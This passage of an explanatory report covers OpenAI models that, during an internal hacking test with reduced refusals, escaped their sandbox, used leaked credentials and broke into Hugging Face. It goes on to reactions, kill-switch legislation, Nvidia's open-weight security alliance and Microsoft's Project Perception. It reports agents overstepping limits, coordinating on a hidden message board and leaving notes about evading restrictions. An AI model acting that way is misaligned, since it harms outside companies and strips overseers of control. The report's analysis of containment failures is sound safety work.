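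## 21 to 26 July 2026: OpenAI says its models were responsible

On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face reported an attack by an unknown AI, OpenAI wrote that "a combination of OpenAI models" had carried out the intrusion during an internal test. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released earlier that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model", which it later called Internal Model 1. Both had run with "reduced cyber refusals".

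OpenAI said the models had gone to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal", a good result on ExploitGym. Chief executive Sam Altman called the intrusion "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" in a social media post quoted in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026).

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini that the company had mentioned two models but that the combination included "different models". This fits Bloomberg's report of a third model, though OpenAI's August account does not support it.

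OpenAI called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" because of the skill involved. It said the attack implied that the hacking abilities seen in tests also work on real systems, and it encouraged security teams to apply for trusted access to its models. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) describes the incident as "a major security failure that the company has turned into a PR opportunity", while accepting that the implications are real. The criticism is fair, because OpenAI's headline said that the two companies "partner to address" a security incident, and readers had to read past it to learn that OpenAI had caused the incident.

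OpenAI also said it had tightened the controls on its research computers, which would slow its research, and had told the software's maker about the zero-day its models had used. It had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, and the two companies were investigating the intrusion together. OpenAI promised better protection and monitoring for future tests.

OpenAI's technical report describes stricter measures than this list suggests. On 20 July, the company blocked all runs of ExploitGym and temporarily cut off outgoing network access from its research sandboxes. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work using Internal Model 1's family of models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of Internal Model 1 itself.

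### The updates of 28 and 29 July

On 28 July, a day after Hugging Face published its longer report, OpenAI added seven points to its statement. It said the model was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. That was a useful correction, because "pre-release" had suggested that customers would soon be using the model. It was less reassuring about research inside AI companies, because a model that nobody planned to sell had still broken into another business. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access to it. On 29 July, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family.

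OpenAI also said the zero-day was in Artifactory, the package service it ran internally. JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has since fixed the flaw, according to Forlini.

The agents had also used login credentials that were already exposed online to access one account on each of four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data. They only read information in the other two, which did not help them attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had found a few similar cases in other tests. It did not name the services but said it was notifying their owners. The relay was probably the application that a Modal customer had put online, but the match is uncertain because that application did not require a login.

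The next day, OpenAI announced that METR and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings.

Neither the statement nor the updates mentioned the message board or the hundreds of agents that had used it. On 24 July, Booth said the public still did not know, among other things, whether the agents had worked together. Experts told Booth that the missing details made it hard to judge how serious the incident was. Most early reactions therefore came from people who did not know about the agents' cooperation, which later became a central part of OpenAI's explanation.

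### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI said on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity, but it did not say when. Four days later, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not realise its agent was responsible until after Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not respond when asked what they were. OpenAI confirmed the main sequence of events in its technical report a month later.

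| Date | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| By 13 July | Detects the intrusion and shuts the agents out, without knowing whose they are | Does not know about the intrusion |
| 16 July | Makes the attack public and says it has told law enforcement | Has not connected the attack to its tests |
| 17 July | Hears from OpenAI as a customer | Asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | Still does not know whose agents they were | Gets an alert about its own systems and traces it to an ExploitGym run, but sees no link to Hugging Face |
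| 20 July | Confirms that it has already replaced two credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere, and makes the connection |
| 21 July | Praises OpenAI's cooperation | Says publicly that its models were responsible |

OpenAI said that it had discovered the activity itself, which was true but incomplete. The alert was about what agents were doing inside OpenAI, and it came six days after Hugging Face had ended the attack on its systems.

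Besides the matching credentials, two details from Hugging Face's investigation linked OpenAI to the intrusion: the address of OpenAI's package service and the outside account where the agents stored their files. Hugging Face told OpenAI about both on 20 July. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first noticed the address. In a post quoted by Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*, Clem Delangue wrote that Hugging Face strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

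Three people also told Reuters about earlier warning signs, saying that an agent had left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, about getting around OpenAI's restrictions. These may well have been messages on the board that OpenAI described in August. Reuters could not establish whether the notes were connected to the Hugging Face attack.

### Loss of control or a badly built sandbox

Some AI safety researchers saw the incident as a loss of control and a warning about stronger models. Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, asked what to expect from much more powerful models "if a model of this capability level cannot be contained". Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies what AI agents can do and why, told Reuters that governments would have to oversee AI labs because competition discouraged the labs from paying for strict security.

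The timing strengthened this view. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, OpenAI had described the separate case of a model escaping its sandbox and posting to GitHub only the day before. Booth gives the same date, so Nolan was probably wrong to date the disclosure to May.

Other specialists blamed the sandbox. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who has audited high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that sandboxes were "notoriously insecure". Nuclear plants often keep their high-risk systems physically disconnected from the internet. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* (2026), cybersecurity expert Junade Ali said OpenAI had given "an offensive cybersecurity agent" indirect access to the internet, which allowed it to escape.

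Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents' access to the package service was "entirely unnecessary". This may be too strong, since the academic paper ExploitGym also let agents download packages. But OpenAI removed the package service from its research sandboxes after the incident, so at least some of its work evidently doesn't require the service.

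Critics also pointed to the missing safeguards. Schneier on Security argues that without safety filters there was "nothing to prevent the models from trying to break out". That is an exaggeration, because some agents in the same tests refused to join the attack, according to OpenAI's August account. The criticism is more convincing when applied to the design of the tests, which needed a stronger sandbox and closer monitoring because the models' refusals had been reduced.

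The two explanations are compatible because they cover different parts of the incident. A weak sandbox explains how the agents could get out, but not why they attacked another company over a test or why other agents with the same opportunity refused. The agents also could not have reached Hugging Face from a sandbox with no outside connection, however persistent they were.

Only the stronger versions of the two views conflict, and neither fits the evidence well. If the sandbox was the whole problem, better engineering should be enough to solve it. OpenAI had closed one route in early July, and agents found another within about a day of the tests resuming. This is evidence against closing routes one at a time, but not against the physical separation Khlaaf described. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Booth that laboratories should improve containment but also prepare for a world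 where "even best practices aren't really good enough".

OpenAI could still stop its models, and did so once it understood what was happening, so it had not lost control in the strongest sense. Nolan distinguishes the incident from one in which a model copies itself to another machine and nobody can locate it or switch it off. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the model had followed the goal it was given in an unexpected way and showed no sign of scheming. But for more than a week OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing, so its ability to stop them was of little use.

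Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, combined the two explanations in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong*. He said that models pursue their goals by any available means unless their developers train them not to, and that competition gives companies little incentive to adopt safety controls voluntarily. OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that both the models' behaviour and its security had to improve.

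### Delangue's case for openness

Delangue, by contrast, said in a comment that OpenAI included in its statement of 21 July that no "single company working in secret" would solve AI safety. He wanted companies to work on it in the open, with broad access to AI for defenders everywhere.

He followed this with specific demands on 25 July. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he had met OpenAI executives and asked them to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study. He also asked for $100 million in computing resources to help build defences.

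Delangue was asking for openness about incidents as well as wider access to AI, and the July events more directly support the call for openness about incidents. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face's disclosure that an attack had taken place, and the companies confirmed the connection by comparing evidence. Neither step required releasing a model's parameters. The case for open-weight models depends more on Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2.

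### The first political reactions

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the news "extremely alarming". According to the Washington Examiner, he wanted mandatory independent safety tests, mandatory disclosure of security incidents and international cooperation. Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm* reports that he called for a congressional hearing on 29 July, after Modal said that an agent had exploited a customer's code on its platform.

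Two other members of the House, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records.

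The Next Web reports that the government could act if, for example, a model resisted a shutdown, killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage. A company without a working kill switch could face fines of $2 million a day, and one that defied an order could face up to $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran cited the OpenAI incident as a reason for the bill, and The Next Web wrote that the timing was "not a coincidence". But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the draft was dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's disclosure. The incident therefore can't have prompted the original proposal, though it may have affected when the sponsors introduced the bill.

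It is also doubtful that the bill would have helped much in July. OpenAI could already shut down its models, but it did not know that it needed to. The bill's reporting duty covers only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The intrusion began during such a test. A regulator could argue that it was no longer part of the test once the agents reached Hugging Face's live systems, but a company could dispute this.

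Six House members from both parties proposed independent security audits for developers of the most powerful models, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Commerce Department would accredit the auditors and create a new post to oversee AI security. These audits would have been more relevant to the July failures, since an auditor could have examined the sandbox and its monitoring beforehand.

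Booth reported that state law had not required OpenAI to disclose the incident. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI companies to report critical safety incidents, but only those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have covered the incident. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final version. OpenAI would still have found it difficult to stay silent, because by 20 July Hugging Face had evidence connecting the company to the attack and had already reported it to law enforcement.

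The two leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, Republican Andy Ogles and Democrat Delia Ramirez, wrote to OpenAI on 31 July. Ogles and Ramirez (2026) wanted to understand the "limitations of security guardrails" and how to make test environments more secure. Their letter cited a Business Insider article, *The Latest OpenAI Drama Made Chinese AI the Hero*.

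## 27 July 2026: the founding of the Open Secure AI Alliance

On Monday 27 July, the day Hugging Face published its longer report on the intrusion, Nvidia and 36 other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance. Its mission, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, is to ensure that "defenders everywhere have open, frontier tools they can trust and control". Frontier tools are close to the best available. The members planned to develop and share open-weight models, harnesses and security software, and use them to find, fix and disclose flaws.

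Nvidia also asked policymakers to treat open models and tools as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and warned that blanket restrictions would leave everyone dependent on a few providers. It called the alliance "a movement" and announced no budget, governing body or membership rules.

The alliance builds on the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and Akrites, two efforts connected with the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts software projects on which competing companies work together. OpenSSF builds security tools, sets out good practice and trains developers (Linux Foundation, *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI*, 2026). TechRadar's *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* describes Akrites as an initiative for responding to AI cyber threats.

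### The first tools

Nvidia listed six contributions from members.

| Contributor | Tool | What it does | Did it exist before the incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | NOOA | Connects models to harnesses in a way that makes an agent's behaviour easier to test, trace and audit | Probably, but the code became public around the launch |
| HPE | SPIFFE/SPIRE | Gives each program or agent a cryptographic identity that other services can check | Yes |
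| Hugging Face | Safetensors | Stores a model's parameters in a file that cannot run hidden code when somebody loads it | Yes |
| IBM and Red Hat | Lightwell | Supplies fixes for open-source software with a digital signature, so users can check their origin | Probably |
| Microsoft | MDASH | Runs specialised agents that look for software flaws, debate them and try to prove that an attack would work | Probably |
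| SpaceXAI | Grok Build | Writes and edits code from a command line | Probably |

The alliance started mostly with work that its members already had. HPE (2026) wrote that it "already contributes" to SPIFFE/SPIRE, and Hugging Face had released Safetensors in 2022. It is less clear when the other projects began, but Nvidia presented them as working software only 11 days after Hugging Face's first disclosure, which is very little time to build any of them from scratch.

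Some of the tools address weaknesses that mattered in July. The agents spread through Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials. SPIFFE/SPIRE lets a service check which program is contacting it, so a copied password alone may not be enough to gain access. It would have helped less once the agents were running commands on Hugging Face's own servers, where they might have used a legitimate program's identity. NOOA could make it easier to follow what agents are doing, which OpenAI had failed to do, though someone still has to act on what it shows. Safetensors would probably not have stopped the break-in, because the agents entered through software that processes datasets, not model files.

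None of the six is a model that could have done GLM-5.2's work, which is an odd gap for an alliance whose main example is an open-weight model analysing an attack. Nvidia said it was also contributing open models and data, but named no new model at the launch. SpaceXAI said only that it planned to release the parameters of its Grok models.

In *NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance Bets Open Models Beat Closed Ones*, Patience, Montenegro and Ashley (2026), analysts at the research firm Futurum, point out that the people who build and release software are the most likely to adopt identity standards and signed fixes, but the alliance addressed its argument to security staff. They add that none of the contributions settles who may give an agent live credentials during an incident, or who can quickly revoke them.

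### Who joined

The Linux Foundation's post of 27 July, the best record of the original membership, lists 37 organisations, including Nvidia and the Linux Foundation itself. The others included large technology companies such as Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, security firms such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, and smaller AI developers such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. Capital One, a bank, and DoorDash, a delivery company, also joined.

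Early reports gave different membership numbers, mostly because they rounded down. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* named two founding members and counted "more than 25 other companies", while StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* reported more than 35 partners besides Nvidia. Both counts are consistent with 37.

Nvidia's page no longer reliably shows who the partners were on the first day, because the company has since extended the list to about 120 names and calls all of them "inaugural partners". Amazon is on the longer list but was not among the original 37. JFrog, whose package software contained the zero-day that OpenAI's models used, is also on the longer list.

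### Who was missing

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta did not join. Some headlines implied that Nvidia had shut out the first three, most clearly SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*, but that article gives no evidence about invitations. Muncaster (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* that the reason for their absence was not clear.

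Patience and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The companies may have disagreed with the alliance's argument or not wanted to support a group built around Nvidia's products, or Nvidia may never have asked them. Nvidia's page invites other organisations to express interest in joining, so a formal ban seems unlikely. It is still unclear whether Nvidia approached the three companies before the launch and whether any of them declined.

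OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all founding sponsors of the Coalition for Secure AI in 2024, alongside Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM, so a general reluctance to work with competitors on security is a poor explanation for their absence from the Open Secure AI Alliance. The earlier coalition develops shared guidance and tools for securing AI systems. It did not require its members to support a campaign for open-weight models, which is a much more awkward cause for companies that sell access to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private.

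Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, and every other Chinese developer were also absent. The Next Web's *A Chinese model saved Hugging Face* reports that Z.ai "has not been invited" but cites no source. A Chinese member would probably have made it harder for the alliance to persuade officials in Washington, who were considering restrictions on Chinese models.

Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at the software company Exabeam, told Muncaster that the leading model developers needed "to be at the table". He also wanted agreed rules on who is liable when an agent goes beyond its task. The alliance's first contributions included no such rules, and OpenAI, the company with the most direct experience of the problem, was not a member.

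### The open letter and the dispute over Chinese models

The alliance was Nvidia's second public initiative in four days. On Friday 24 July, Nvidia and Microsoft led a group of companies in calling on policymakers to support open-weight models, as Fortune (2026) reported. Their open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories at first. Ten of them, including Hugging Face, became founding members of the alliance.

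Most of the letter is about economics. The signatories argued that open-weight models let businesses and universities use advanced AI without training their own, increase competition, and keep customers from being tied to a single provider. On cybersecurity, a smaller part of their case, they wrote that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can study open-weight models and find their faults. They did not mention the Hugging Face incident, although OpenAI had accepted responsibility for it three days earlier.

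According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the immediate cause of the letter was instead the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering a response, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of improper distillation. Distillation means using one model's outputs to help train another. According to The Next Web, the White House accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5.

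The letter defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique but accepted that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models were a real concern. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told CNBC, in remarks quoted by The Next Web, that the debate in Washington was about "whether or not to tolerate Chinese IP theft" rather than openness. He expected any action to target Chinese companies, not open-weight models in general.

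That distinction matters less for a company in Hugging Face's position. The Next Web notes that the most capable open-weight models were Chinese, so restrictions on Chinese developers could also deprive American defenders of the best open-weight models. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed such restrictions, calling the Chinese models "excellent" and saying American companies should "absolutely" be allowed to use them.

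OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July. But OpenAI said advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly supported the push for open models while the company held off signing the letter, according to HotHardware. OpenAI and Google then signed over the weekend. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

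Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign the letter, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its position on the letter is much clearer than its position on the alliance. Chief executive Dario Amodei explained why Anthropic didn't sign in a statement on its website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and agreed with much of the letter, but he disagreed with its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

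A campaign against restrictions on open-weight models was already under way when Nvidia launched the alliance. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reports that the incident "directly galvanized" the new group. This fits the launch text, which relies heavily on the incident, but not the earlier letter. The July attack gave the campaign a concrete security example that the letter had lacked.

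### Did GLM-5.2 contain the attack?

Nvidia cites Hugging Face's investigation as an example. It says closed AI tools blocked the investigation because they could not distinguish attackers from defenders, and that Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2 on its own machines "to analyze more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion". Huang made the same argument in a post on X, quoted by The Next Web, writing that an open-weight model had "helped contain the intrusion".

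The evidence for the refusals and the analysis is good, although the models Hugging Face later named were all Anthropic's. The evidence for the claim about containment is weaker. Hugging Face credited GLM-5.2 only with analysis in its disclosure of 16 July, and the model must have finished that work after staff shut the agents out.

Most readers would take Nvidia's sentence to mean that GLM-5.2 helped stop an attack in progress, but Hugging Face's first account does not support that. The word "contain" is defensible in a broader sense. Security teams often count cancelling stolen credentials as part of containing an attack, since an intruder could otherwise use them to return, and GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face find stolen secrets that its first search had missed.

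Other accounts went further. The Linux Foundation wrote that Hugging Face had faced "an imminent cyberattack" and could analyse and fix the problem "only because of their access to open models". SiliconANGLE reported in *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) that GLM-5.2 had helped to "repel the attack". Hugging Face had claimed that the model reduced days of work to hours, which implies that its staff could have done the analysis without it, but more slowly.

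Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, used similar language in September, when he said that the company "couldn't defend ourselves" with closed models and had to use open ones, according to CNBC's *Nvidia Founder & CEO Jensen Huang and Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue* (2026). His description gives the model a bigger role than the company's first disclosure did, though it is not wrong, since investigation is part of defence.

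The corrected version still supports the alliance to some extent. A company investigating a serious attack found the leading hosted models unreliable and used an open-weight model for the analysis. But this is a single case of analysis after an attack, so it does not show that open-weight models are better at detecting or stopping attacks.

### Attackers can use the same models

GLM-5.2's licence allowed unrestricted commercial use without registration, according to SAN. This let Hugging Face start work without asking permission, but attackers can do the same. Gene Moody, a technology executive at the security company Action1, told Muncaster that once a model is running in isolation, its safety controls become "just another layer of software" that users can change or remove.

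Huang's answer, which he gave to CNBC, is that defenders far outnumber attackers and that open models let defenders work together. Delangue argued in the same interview that the greatest danger comes from a large difference in power between two sides. He said that if everybody has the same tools, defence will improve along with attack.

The weakness in this argument is that defenders cannot all use the tools equally well. Patience and colleagues note that running a frontier model requires powerful hardware and technical skill, which Hugging Face had but most corporate security teams lack. An attacker may need only one organisation that is slow to fix a flaw. Having more defenders does not help much if many cannot run the model or act on what it finds.

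Shared tools can partly make up for this. A well-equipped team can use a model to find a flaw in widely used software and send the fix to everyone who uses it, though the fix protects only those who install it. MDASH and Lightwell support this kind of work, which is a stronger example of Huang's advantage than a company running its own model in an emergency.

Amodei thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help somebody turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The example applies less well to cybersecurity, because a software fix can reach users far faster than a new vaccine. Amodei does not make a comparable case for software in his post, and he wants testing to settle the question.

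On ExploitGym, GLM-5.1, the predecessor of the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used, came far behind the leading closed models. This is limited evidence that a model can be useful for investigating attacks without being among the best at carrying them out, since GLM-5.2 may have been considerably better than GLM-5.1.

If so, the incident supports a narrower claim than the alliance's. Nvidia wrote that defenders need "open, frontier agentic systems". Hugging Face's experience shows that they need a capable model that will read malicious code, though that model may not have to match the strongest closed ones. This matters because the most capable models would also help attackers most. Defenders may well need something closer to the frontier, however, to find unknown flaws before attackers do.

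### Released weights cannot be recalled

A developer cannot withdraw a model's weights (its trained parameters) after releasing them. Amodei gives this as one reason that open-weight models potentially pose a higher risk.

In their letter, supporters of open weights call the risks "real and distinct" and acknowledge that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". In the alliance's launch text, Nvidia proposes combining openness with strong safeguards, rules against misuse, thorough testing and quick repairs. Testing and repairs can help protect systems that attackers might target, but safeguards inside a model are less convincing because a user can retrain the model to remove them.

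Nvidia and Delangue also argue that keeping weights private does not make a model safe. Delangue told CNBC that "locking everything behind closed doors doesn't work". The July incident is good evidence for their argument, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were closed, and Internal Model 1 had never been available to the public.

But the same incident also shows an advantage of closed weights. Although they did not prevent the attack, they allowed OpenAI to deactivate Internal Model 1 once it understood what had happened. OpenAI could not have done this if thousands of people had already downloaded the model.

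None of the OpenAI models involved in the July attack had open weights, so the attack was a weak test of Amodei's argument about open weights, although Axios described it as a "live test". It tested OpenAI's control over its own models and provides little evidence about what happens after a public release.

The alliance often compares open-weight models with open-source software, which programmers can read, correct and improve. The Linux Foundation says open source succeeded because it is "observable". The comparison works well for harnesses and security tools, which are ordinary software, but less well for weights, which nobody can read in the same way. Researchers can still run experiments on open weights that a closed model's provider would not allow. Patience and colleagues add that a developer can release weights without the training data, so outsiders may not know what the model learned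 from.

The two sides are closer on policy than the public argument suggested. Amodei opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, partly because criminals would still have them. He wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to undergo mandatory safety tests before release. He also supports limits on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation.

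The alliance supports "rigorous evaluation" and objects to blanket restrictions, so it could in principle accept such tests. A failed test would be harder to deal with for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A provider could release a closed model with stronger filters and adjust them later, but the developer of an open-weight model might have to keep the weights private, at least until it found a safeguard that users could not easily remove. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might help, but he presents it only as promising.

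### Would trusted access be enough?

If the main problem in July was that hosted models refused, the simplest solution might be to give security teams versions that refuse less. OpenAI already had a trusted access programme for this purpose. On 22 July a spokesperson told Axios that the United States needed a national framework to, among other things, get the most powerful tools "into the hands of cyber defenders".

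With trusted access, unlike with open weights, the provider can give a strong model to a hospital's security team without giving it to everyone else, and can withdraw it from a customer who misuses it. A small organisation also would not need to buy expensive hardware to run the model.

But trusted access to a hosted model would not have let Hugging Face keep the attack data on its own machines. A provider could in theory install a closed model there, but it would then have to trust the customer to protect the weights. Defenders would also still depend on the provider and on governments. The US government's action against Fable 5 in June had shown that access to a leading hosted model could disappear at short notice.

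Nvidia wrote at the launch that "the world needs both closed and open models", and Huang told CNBC that he recommends using closed models as much as possible because they are convenient and very good. In the same interview he argued that defence could not depend on "just one or two companies". The alliance's case is most persuasive as an argument for using both kinds of model. A security team could use a hosted model for most of its work and keep an open-weight model ready in case the hosted one refuses, becomes unavailable or cannot safely receive the data.

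That argument requires at least one open-weight model that is good enough for defensive work and that the team may legally use, but it does not require every new frontier model to have open weights. In July, the model that met this need was Chinese. By September, Huang was pointing to an American alternative, a security system that CrowdStrike had built with Nvidia's open Nemotron models.

### Who benefits

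Nvidia has a commercial reason to support open-weight models, because training or running any model can increase demand for its chips, whoever developed it. In September, Huang told CNBC that cloud providers accounted for about half of Nvidia's business and that open models largely drove the other half.

Patience and colleagues see a further motive behind NOOA. If other companies adopt it, Nvidia will influence how the industry tests and monitors agents, even though it gives the code away. They compare this with CUDA, the programming platform that helped to establish Nvidia's chips as the standard for AI. Many other members sell products that run on another company's AI. They have reason to want strong open-weight models, which they can run themselves and which put pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic to keep prices down.

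The closed laboratories have the opposite interest. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money by selling access to their models, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios noted that more open-weight models could reduce their profit margins. Critics of the two companies, including David Sacks, warned of regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had "never been my goal".

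Nvidia also profits when closed models do well, so the dispute is not simply between Nvidia and its rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic are among its largest customers, and HotHardware reported that Nvidia was discussing financial guarantees of around $250 billion to help OpenAI secure a data centre campus in Ohio. Nvidia's interests explain why it wants as many models as possible, but they don't show whether its security argument is right.

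Hugging Face provided the main evidence for that argument, and its business depends on open models. On 3 September, Nvidia announced a deal to buy it for $12.9 billion. Delangue said that the incident had helped show the importance of open models, and that he approached Huang because Hugging Face needed more resources. He said the talks began after the open letter of 24 July. By that timeline, they cannot have shaped Hugging Face's account of the refusals and of GLM-5.2, which it published eight days before the letter.

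## 27 July to early August 2026: Microsoft's Project Perception and the Developpez.com report

On 27 July, the day Nvidia launched the alliance, Microsoft announced Project Perception at an event in San Francisco. Perception is a commercial system in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a company's computers, decide which ones matter and help repair them. Microsoft was also a founding member of the alliance. In early August, the French technology site Developpez.com covered both launches in one article about the intrusion into Hugging Face.

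### Red, blue and green agents

Microsoft's launch post, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, divides Perception's agents into three groups. Red agents look for ways an attacker could get in. Blue agents investigate what the red agents find and judge which weaknesses are a serious risk. Green agents make repairs and strengthen defences. The colours come from human security teams, where a red team attacks its own employer as a test and a blue team defends.

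All the agents share a constantly updated record of the customer's machines, accounts and recent activity. Microsoft builds this record from its existing security products so that agents do not have to reconstruct the situation from raw logs each time. An orchestrator agent assigns the work and a message channel carries information between agents, according to Montenegro (2026), in *Microsoft’s Project Perception Bets on Agents That Act, Not Just Alert*. Components called actuators carry out decisions, for example by cutting a machine off from the network. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft’s Latest Security Play*, notes that Microsoft gave no details of how the actuators work.

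OpenAI's agents had improvised a similar channel in July, when they used an unintended message board to divide up an attack. Microsoft built its channel deliberately and says on its current product page that Perception logs every action an agent takes.

### An invented example

Microsoft's first demonstrations covered only web applications, according to Forrester's *Microsoft’s Project Perception Announcement And How To Implement It Right*. The example below is invented, but its steps follow those Forrester describes.

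An online shop has a page where customers can look up their orders, but a programming mistake lets logged-in customers open other people's orders too. A blue agent reads a report that criminals are using this kind of mistake to steal data from shops, and it passes the report to a red agent. The red agent finds the page on the shop's website and confirms that one test customer can see another's order.

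A blue agent then gives the mistake a high priority because the page is on the public website and leads to real names and addresses. The same mistake on a practice copy of the site, with made-up customers, would get a low priority. The agent also writes a rule that warns staff if one account opens an unusual number of orders.

A green agent writes a correction that makes the page check who owns an order. It submits this as a pull request, a proposed change that other people can examine before it becomes part of the program. One of the shop's developers then has to read the correction, test it, and accept or reject it. Until then, the live website stays as it was.

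If a blue agent also found signs that someone had already used the mistake to break into the shop's server, the safest response might be to disconnect the server at once. In the first preview, an employee would have had to approve that too, because Microsoft had left out autonomous repairs. The company planned to let agents take reversible steps on their own later in 2026, such as isolating a machine. Riskier steps, such as installing a fix on a running machine, would still need a person's approval.

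Montenegro, who also co-wrote Futurum's assessment of the alliance, thinks this caution is right but points out that it limits the product where it is most valuable. Microsoft claims one Perception workflow replaces about 146 hours of specialist work. Checking each result carefully would use up some of the time saved, but without careful checks, the specialists' approval offers little protection. David Weston, who leads AI security at Microsoft, said the company still had to "earn the right" to give the agents more independence, according to Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026).

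### How the system chooses a model

Perception uses several models and selects one for each task according to quality, reliability, speed and cost. Microsoft's researchers test models on real security work to find out which is best at each task. McCann (2026) explains in *What Is Microsoft’s Project Perception and Can It Match Anthropic’s Mythos?* that small, cheap models can handle routine work such as reading logs and sorting warnings, which leaves the expensive models for the hardest questions.

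Cost matters more for these agents than for a chatbot because they run all the time. Customers pay by usage, and Montenegro doubts that their bills will stay predictable at scale.

A system with several models could in principle also switch to another model when one refuses a request, which would have helped Hugging Face in July. Microsoft does not mention refusals when it explains how Perception chooses a model, although they could count under reliability.

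### How MDASH finds flaws

Perception is the whole system. MDASH, which Microsoft contributed to the alliance, is a narrower harness that searches source code for flaws and passes its findings to Perception. MAI-Cyber-1-Flash is a model that runs inside MDASH. Some coverage of the launch confused the three, which matters because nearly all the published results are for MDASH.

Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) introduced MDASH on 12 May. The name is short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness". It coordinates more than 100 specialised agents in five stages:

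1. **Prepare.** MDASH indexes the code and studies past changes to work out where an attacker might get in.
2. **Scan.** Auditor agents examine the most exposed parts and write up each suspected flaw with their evidence.
3. **Validate.** A second group of agents argues for and against each finding, mainly over whether an attacker could reach the flaw and use it.
4. **Dedupe.** MDASH merges reports that describe the same flaw.
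5. **Prove.** Where the type of flaw allows it, agents build an input that should trigger the flaw and run it.

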